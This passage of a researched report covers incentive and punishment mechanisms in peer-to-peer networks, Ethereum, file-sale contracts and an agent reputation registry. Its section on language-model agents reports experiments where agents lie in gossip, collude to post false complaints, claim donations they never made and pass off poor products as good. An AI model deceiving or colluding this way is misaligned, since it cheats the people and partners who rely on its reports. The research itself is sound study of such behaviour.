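An attacker can also earn a high score by delivering messages first. The attack in *Attacking P2P Networks* (Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen, 2026) uses the rule that a node with too many mesh neighbours keeps the four with the best scores and picks most of the others at random. If an attacker has four connections to a node and delivers more than four fifths of all messages first, divided evenly among them, each connection earns more than a fifth of the credit, while all the honest neighbours together earn less than a fifth. The attacker therefore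 keeps the four places given to the best scorers, and repeatedly adds more identities until they fill the random places as well. It then forwards just enough messages to keep its scores up and withholds the rest.

In the model, an attacker with 100 randomly placed machines, linked by a private network with 80 per cent of the usual delay, could win the four places at about a fifth of all nodes. Taking over one node would take less than three and a half minutes. The attacker also needs 1 or 2 per cent of all identities to replace neighbours that the victim chose itself. The model places nodes evenly on a flat square. The analysis leaves out announcements from outside the victim's mesh, through which the victim might still learn of the missing messages.

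Scoring settings also differ between the programs that run a node. A report on Immunefi, a platform for disclosing security flaws, found that the Nimbus program deducted nothing for invalid messages in most topics. On an Ethereum developers' call, *P2P networking #6 August 12, 2026*, one participant presented Waggle, a protocol that would leave scoring to the applications.

### Contradictory votes and missing votes

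A node with a bad score loses only its neighbours, but a validator has more to lose because it has deposited at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. Each validator signs a vote about every six and a half minutes. Blocks become final once validators holding two thirds of the deposits have voted for them.

If a validator signs two different blocks for the same time slot, or two votes that contradict each other, Ethereum "slashes" it, which means confiscating part of its deposit and expelling it. Anyone who has both signed messages can submit them as proof of misbehaviour, and every node can check the signatures, so nobody has to trust an accuser. The proof doesn't establish the motive, because an owner who runs the same validator on two machines, so that one can take over if the other fails, may sign contradictory votes by accident.

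A missing vote leaves no evidence to submit. The validator's machine may have crashed, its owner may be careless, or other validators may have left its vote out of their blocks. Ethereum doesn't try to find out which. It deducts about three quarters of what a timely vote would have earned, and the validator can resume voting at any time. After a day offline, it can earn the money back in less than a day.

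The deductions grow if so many validators are absent that no block becomes final for more than four voting rounds. In round *n* of such a failure, each absent validator loses roughly *n*/2²⁴ of its deposit, which adds up to about *n*²/2²⁵ over the *n* rounds. With 225 rounds a day, the total loss is 0.15 per cent after one day, 7 per cent after a week and almost half after three weeks. These deductions shrink the absent validators' deposits until the validators still voting hold two thirds of the total and can make blocks final again. An honest validator whose connection has failed loses as much as one that stays offline to sabotage the network.

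Ethereum thus slashes validators for prohibited actions and uses the other penalty for failures to act, although slashing is not always the larger loss. Since an upgrade in 2025, a slashed validator at first loses only 1/4,096 of its deposit, or about 0.008 ether out of 32. About 18 days later it loses a further share, equal to three times the proportion of all deposits held by validators slashed around the same time. If that proportion is 1 per cent, each loses another 3 per cent, and if it is a third, they lose everything. A validator slashed alone for signing twice by mistake may therefore lose less than one that is absent for a week while no blocks become final.

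Validators can also gain by withholding another's message. Each validator's share of the rewards falls as more join, so they have a reason to leave a newcomer's deposit out of their blocks. Martin and Jung (2018), in *Rationality-proof consensus*, sketch a blockchain based on the BAR model that punishes this. A newcomer sends its request through several members. If the next block leaves the request out, each of those members signs a statement of suspicion, and the block's producer loses its reward if there are *f* + 1 statements. Because the penalty rests on accusations alone, an honest producer is safe only if at most *f* members would lie and the requests arrived in time.

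### Why nobody can prove that block data were hidden

Hidden block data is harder to prove than a missing vote, which shows up on the blockchain. Many services process transactions outside Ethereum and publish the data on Ethereum in large packages called blobs, so that anyone can check the results. The block contains only a short cryptographic commitment to each blob. If the publisher releases the commitment but hides the blob, others can see that there should be data but cannot check it.

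One might let anyone raise an alarm and then punish whoever was at fault. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, explained why this fails. Consider two histories:

| Time | The publisher hid the data | The challenger lied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The publisher releases only the commitment | The publisher releases the commitment and the data |
| 2 | The challenger raises an alarm | The challenger raises an alarm |
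| 3 | The publisher releases the data | The data are still available |
| 4 | A late observer sees an alarm and complete data | A late observer sees an alarm and complete data |

Someone who was online at time 2 may know what happened but can't prove it to the late observer. Signatures don't help, because the publisher signed the same messages in both histories.

There is also no workable reward for the challenger. If an alarm earns money whenever the data then appear, people will raise false alarms about data that were never missing. If it earns nothing, an attacker can keep raising alarms for free and make everyone download all the data to check. If challengers have to pay, an honest one loses money each time a publisher responds by releasing the data.

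### Checking for hidden data by sampling

To detect withheld data, each Ethereum node checks a small random part of the data itself. Sampling alone would not be enough, because if a publisher hid one of 64 pieces, a node that requested eight at random would fail to notice 87.5 per cent of the time.

The publisher must therefore first add redundant pieces with an erasure code, much as BAR-B's software does for backups. Under PeerDAS, the system that Ethereum introduced with its Fusaka upgrade in December 2025, the extended data form 128 columns, and any 64 are enough. To hide anything, the publisher must now withhold at least 65 columns. A node that picks eight different columns at random receives them all only if all eight are among the 63 that remain:

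63/128 × 62/127 × … × 56/121 ≈ 0.0027.

| Columns sampled | Chance of missing the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 4 | 5.6% |
| 8 | 0.27% |
| 16 | 0.0004% |

Of 10,000 nodes that each sampled eight columns, about 27 would wrongly conclude that the data were available. Each column comes with a cryptographic proof, so the publisher can't answer with fake data.

In PeerDAS, a publisher can work out which columns a particular node will request, because they follow from the node's public identity and stay the same from block to block. It can then fool that node by releasing only those columns. But if it releases more than 63 columns in all, others can rebuild the rest, so it can't fool most nodes this way.

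A validator that can't get its columns doesn't vote for the block, but it can accept the block if the columns arrive later. Nobody has to decide who was at fault, so an honest publisher with a slow connection risks losing the reward for its block, just as a publisher that hides data does.

The scheme still needs nodes to store columns and send them to others. An ordinary node must keep at least four columns to serve, and one that runs validators at least eight. Ethereum doesn't pay nodes for serving columns. It also doesn't take any of their deposit for refusing, because a refusal is as hard to prove as the hiding of a blob. Neighbours can work out which columns a node should have, and can stop dealing with it if it doesn't supply them. Validators all benefit when the data is available, because they earn less when blocks fail. But each would gain by leaving the uploading to the others, as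 with any public good.

Much of the burden falls on "supernodes", which keep all 128 columns and can rebuild missing ones. Nodes whose validators hold a combined 4,096 ether or more must keep all the columns. The network would depend less on supernodes if smaller nodes could repair gaps themselves. *Hegota Headliner*, a proposal for a future upgrade, would have nodes store rows of the data as well as columns, so they could rebuild part of the data without having half the columns. ZODAS, another proposal from the August 2026 call, has a similar aim.

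Developers are also trying to reduce how much data nodes must send. *Gossipsub's Partial Messages Extension and Cell Level dissemination* describes a change that lets nodes exchange single cells, each one blob's part of a column. A node often has most of the blobs already, because they circulate with pending transactions before they enter a block. The node can calculate those blobs' cells itself and request only the missing ones, as Offchain Labs' *partial columns* explains. The text in Ethereum Improvement Proposals makes requesting cells the default, whereas GossipSub usually sends everything unasked. A test network for the change, *blob-devnet-0* (2026), started on 21 January 2026.

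If nodes mostly request what they need, a node can more easily notice a neighbour that ignores its request than one that fails to forward a message the node didn't know about.

### Selling a file through a contract

A blockchain can also settle exchanges between two parties who don't trust each other. *FairSwap*, which Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust published in 2018, is a protocol for selling a file. Two parties can't guarantee a fair exchange on their own, so a smart contract on the blockchain acts as the third party. Sending the whole file through the contract would be very expensive, so the contract checks the contents only if the buyer complains, and then only a tiny part of them.

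Suppose a buyer wants a 1 MB file and knows its hash. The seller cuts the file into 1,024 pieces of 1 KB and builds a hash tree: it hashes the pieces in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. This should equal the hash the buyer knows. The sale then proceeds as follows:

1. The seller encrypts all the pieces and all the hashes in the tree, and sends them directly to the buyer. It gives the contract one short value that commits it to these encrypted items and another that commits it to the key.
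2. The buyer checks that the items match the first value and deposits the price in the contract.
3. The seller publishes the key through the contract.
4. The buyer decrypts the file. If it is correct, the buyer does nothing, and the contract pays the seller after a deadline.

If the seller sent a wrong file, the tree must contain an error. Either the top hash is not the one the buyer wanted, or somewhere a hash doesn't match the two items below it. The buyer sends the contract just those three items, with evidence that they belong to what the seller committed to. The contract decrypts them, repeats the hash calculation and refunds the buyer. The complaint is roughly 3 KB, however the seller altered the rest of the file.

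This makes a wrong file provable, but both parties can still go silent:

| Who goes silent | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | After receiving the encrypted file | The seller has wasted an upload and a transaction fee, and the buyer has a file it can't read |
| Seller | After the buyer has deposited the price | The buyer gets the money back at the deadline, but has lost a fee and the use of the money |
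| Buyer | After the seller has published the key | The contract pays the seller |

Neither can get the other's item this way, but a malicious party can waste the other's resources, and a selfish one can use the delay to its advantage. For example, after the buyer has paid in, the seller can withhold the key and accept a better offer for exclusive use of the data.

The contract could discourage this by requiring a deposit from the seller too, and giving it to the buyer if the key doesn't arrive in time. That would work because the key has to go through the contract, where everyone can see whether it arrived. A deposit couldn't secure the encrypted file in the same way, because the seller sends the file directly to the buyer. If the buyer says it never came, nothing in the contract shows which of them is lying.

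An honest buyer must also get its complaint into a block before the deadline. A seller that sent garbage still gets paid if the buyer's connection fails after the key appears, or if the seller bribes validators to leave the complaint out of their blocks until the deadline passes. A longer deadline makes both less likely, but every honest seller then waits longer for its money.

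## Language-model agents: reciprocity, reputation and punishment in experiments

The programs in the earlier cases follow rules their developers wrote, so an owner who wants to cheat has to install different software. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can decide in each exchange whether to deliver. Researchers usually test such agents by describing a game in words and asking for a move. The move may depend on the wording of the description and the model's training as well as on the payoffs.

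### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds the agents are paired at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, chooses how many units to give up. The recipient gets twice that number. Donors and recipients swap roles in the next round, and no pair meets twice, so a donor can profit from giving only if later partners reward it. Agents finish with 10 units each if nobody gives, and with an average of 30,720 if every donor gives everything.

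Before deciding, the donor sees a short history of earlier donations. In round 4, for example, it sees what share of their units the recipient A gave to B in round 3, B gave to C in round 2, and C gave to D in round 1. B's donation to C matters because A may have been stingy towards B only because B was stingy towards C.

After the last round, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the survivors for the next game. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents gave more over time on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and GPT-4o gave less and less in all five runs. Cooperation failed in two of Claude's five runs, where first-generation donors gave 44 and 47 per cent of their units on average, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the other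 three. There may be a threshold between 47 and 50 per cent, but five runs are too few to establish one.

In a second version, a donor could also punish a recipient by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o agents punished in under 2 per cent, and their results hardly changed. Claude's groups finished richer than in the first version, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, a handful of times across all five runs. The threat of punishment alone may have been enough to produce this gain, or the gain may be partly luck, since Claude's runs varied widely.

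The computer supplied the traces, so no agent could lie about its past, hide it or change its name. A donor that gave nothing also couldn't claim that a network failure had stopped its donation.

It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from rewards for generosity. Its new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, while GPT-4o's were often less so. If a model tends to revise any strategy in one direction, giving will rise or fall over the generations even if generosity has no effect on survival. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the donor game can't rule this out, and adds a condition without selection to its own experiment.

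### Newer models and partners they know

Newer models have replaced those three models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models played ten rounds and knew which would be the last. A purely selfish player that expects its partner to be selfish too would defect in every round, but most models didn't. The table shows how often three of them cooperated in games of this kind.

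| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit-for-tat and often cooperates even when nobody can punish it any more. Gemini 3 Pro usually cooperates but always defects in the last round. All the models got the same kind of prompt, so the differences probably come from training. Behaviour also changes from version to version. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. An owner who updates an agent's model may therefore unintentionally change how the agent treats its partners.

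Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall rate, at 71.5 per cent. Affonso compares this directly with GPT-5 Nano's 1.5 per cent, but the two models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once in each pairing, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of incentives by keeping the models the same and changing the game. It used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximize its own points. It ran each combination of players three times in each of four games. In the repeated versions, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. The prisoner's dilemma is the exchange from the start of this report with β = 2, so a discount factor of one half is enough to sustain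 cooperation. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| What the agents face | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single meeting | 0.07 |
| The same partner every round | 0.59 |
| A new partner every round, whose recent moves they can see | 0.32 |
| The same, with the recent moves of the partner's own partners as well | 0.23 |

When they met only once, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The rise to 0.59 is good evidence that they respond to incentives, and they mostly referred to their own gain in their written reasoning.

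Reputation worked much less well, although the theory allows full cooperation there too. Agents punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. Information about the partner's partners made matters worse, although it had helped in the donor game, where Claude's groups improved less when the trace covered only one step. The records were again accurate, so lying can't explain the poor result.

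Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored best. With fixed partners, the average payoff rose to 0.99, because models that defected too much lost users. They couldn't do the same calculation for games in which partners changed.

### Gossip among strangers

Those experiments supplied an accurate record automatically. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) left the reporting to the agents. In its game, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give its partner a larger benefit *b*, and only the two of them see whether it does. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism. In the next round, the donor becomes a recipient and meets a new partner.

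A donor that refuses saves *c* now. If its next partner has read the complaint and refuses, the donor loses *b* one round later. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing if δ*b* ≥ *c*, the same condition as for tit-for-tat. Without messages, the next partner doesn't know about the refusal, so refusing is always better.

Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models, using a discount factor of 0.99 and no final round. The table shows how often donors gave.

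| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |

The three lowest figures with gossip are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points.

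When the agents were told that the game would end, the reasoning models mostly refused to give, even when gossip was possible, while some of the chat models went on giving. The reasoning models also gave less when the discount factor was lower. Their behaviour followed the incentives more closely, whereas some chat models seem to have given by habit. But these incentives came only from the prompt. Each agent made just four decisions as a donor, even when the game was described as endless.

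Agents could lie in their messages, and Zhu and colleagues tested several kinds of misconduct:

- One agent always refused to give and never posted anything. The others gave it less and less as its victims' complaints spread.
- Two colluders always refused, praised each other and made false complaints about everyone else. With most models, though not all, they earned less than the honest agents, who compared the gossip with their own experience.
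- In another version, donors could report on themselves. Agents using weaker models sometimes refused to give and claimed that they had given, which lowered their own payoffs in the long run.

No agent could return under a new name. Agents lost nothing by reporting, and the set-up asked every recipient for a message, so the experiment can't show whether victims would complain unprompted when staying silent is to their advantage, as it was for Bob in Ali and Miller's model. Victims could also always recognize a refusal, which they couldn't on a network that loses messages.

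Cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or 0 and didn't tell the agents which was good. Even when the agents knew what the digits meant, several models did worse than with full sentences.

### A market where sellers can lie

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all using the older GPT-4o. They ran each condition five times, with ten rounds per run. Sellers could make a good product for $4 or a poor one for $2, and the prices were fixed at $8 for good products and $3 for poor ones. Passing off a poor product as good earned the seller $6, compared with $4 for an honest sale of a good one, and left the buyer $4 worse off. Buyers discovered the quality only after paying, and could then rate the seller.

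In the second condition, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit, which Lei and colleagues call a warrant. A buyer who received a poor product instead of a good one could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the seller's $8 deposit. If buyers challenge a share *p* of such lies, a lie backed by a deposit earns the seller 6 − 8*p* on average. That is less than the $4 from an honest sale once *p* exceeds one quarter.

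With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented about 46 of the 357 products they sold per run, or 13 per cent. When they could offer deposits, they misrepresented 14 of 462, or 3 per cent, and both buyers and sellers earned more.

The payoffs explain neither figure, so the result doesn't show that punishment worked by making lying unprofitable. The buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller that cared only about profit would have spent its $18 budget on nine poor products, sold them all as good and made $54 per round. Selling good products honestly would have earned it $16. Deposits didn't change that, because they were optional and a seller could still earn $6 per lie without one. GPT-4o was mostly honest even though lying was more profitable, and it became more honest when the rules mentioned a penalty that it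 could easily have avoided.

Another test suggests that wording mattered more than money. Lei and colleagues let the sellers talk to one another and posted a warning about higher fees, a price war or a debt that was due. None of this changed the payoffs. With ratings alone, sellers then made only 7 to 10 misrepresented sales per run, about a fifth of the earlier number, although the warnings were meant to tempt them into fraud.

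Sellers could also whitewash, because the prompt included a command to refresh their reputation and re-enter the market. In separate interviews, 63 per cent of answers favoured using it, and every seller said it would sell poor products in a final round. But the questions were leading. The one about re-entry described the seller as having many bad reviews for its "past fraudulent behavior", whether or not this was true. Lei and colleagues report that some sellers did re-enter, but ratings didn't affect sales, so a clean record didn't help them sell. Buyers could leave a purchase unrated and were prompted to rate honestly, so their honest ratings don't show that they would rate honestly without the prompt.

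### ERC-8004: a public register of agents

Agents that trade for real money need records that anyone can look up. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, went live on 29 January 2026 to provide them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes it as a companion to x402, the payment system in the Anduin study, meant to help agents decide whom to trust. The standard has three parts:

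- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. Anybody can register, so an agent with a bad record can start again for the price of a transaction. An owner can also transfer an agent's identity to somebody else.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Any account except those of the agent's owner and authorized operators can post a number with labels of its choice, and may link to evidence such as a payment. Reviewers can revoke their feedback, but it stays visible.
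- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. It was not yet running on the main networks in May 2026.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
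| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records without evidence of any payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The Sybil figures are the least certain because the method flags reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source, which could be an exchange that unrelated people use. But the largest flagged groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which looks automated.

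Registrations have continued to grow. A later revision of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. Part of the growth is consistent with people opening many accounts hoping to receive free tokens.

Faking a score is very cheap. Posting a rating on Base cost a median of $0.0027, and one rating can be enough because the registry accepts almost any number and summarizes ratings with a plain average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but one extra rating of 100 would still lift the typical agent above 90. The median agent whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace had received only $0.70, so there had been little to steal so far, and they did not measure whether anybody lost money.

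The standard's designers warn against averaging everyone's feedback. They expect users to choose which reviewers to count or to rely on outside services that score the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found no established system of that kind. They recommend using medians, limiting the influence of each reviewer and each source of funds, and requiring every review to refer to a real payment or task.

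Requiring a payment would shut out reviewers who never bought anything, although an owner could still pay himself from a second account and review the purchase. It would help a cheated buyer less because, as with Anduin, a payment record doesn't show whether the service arrived.
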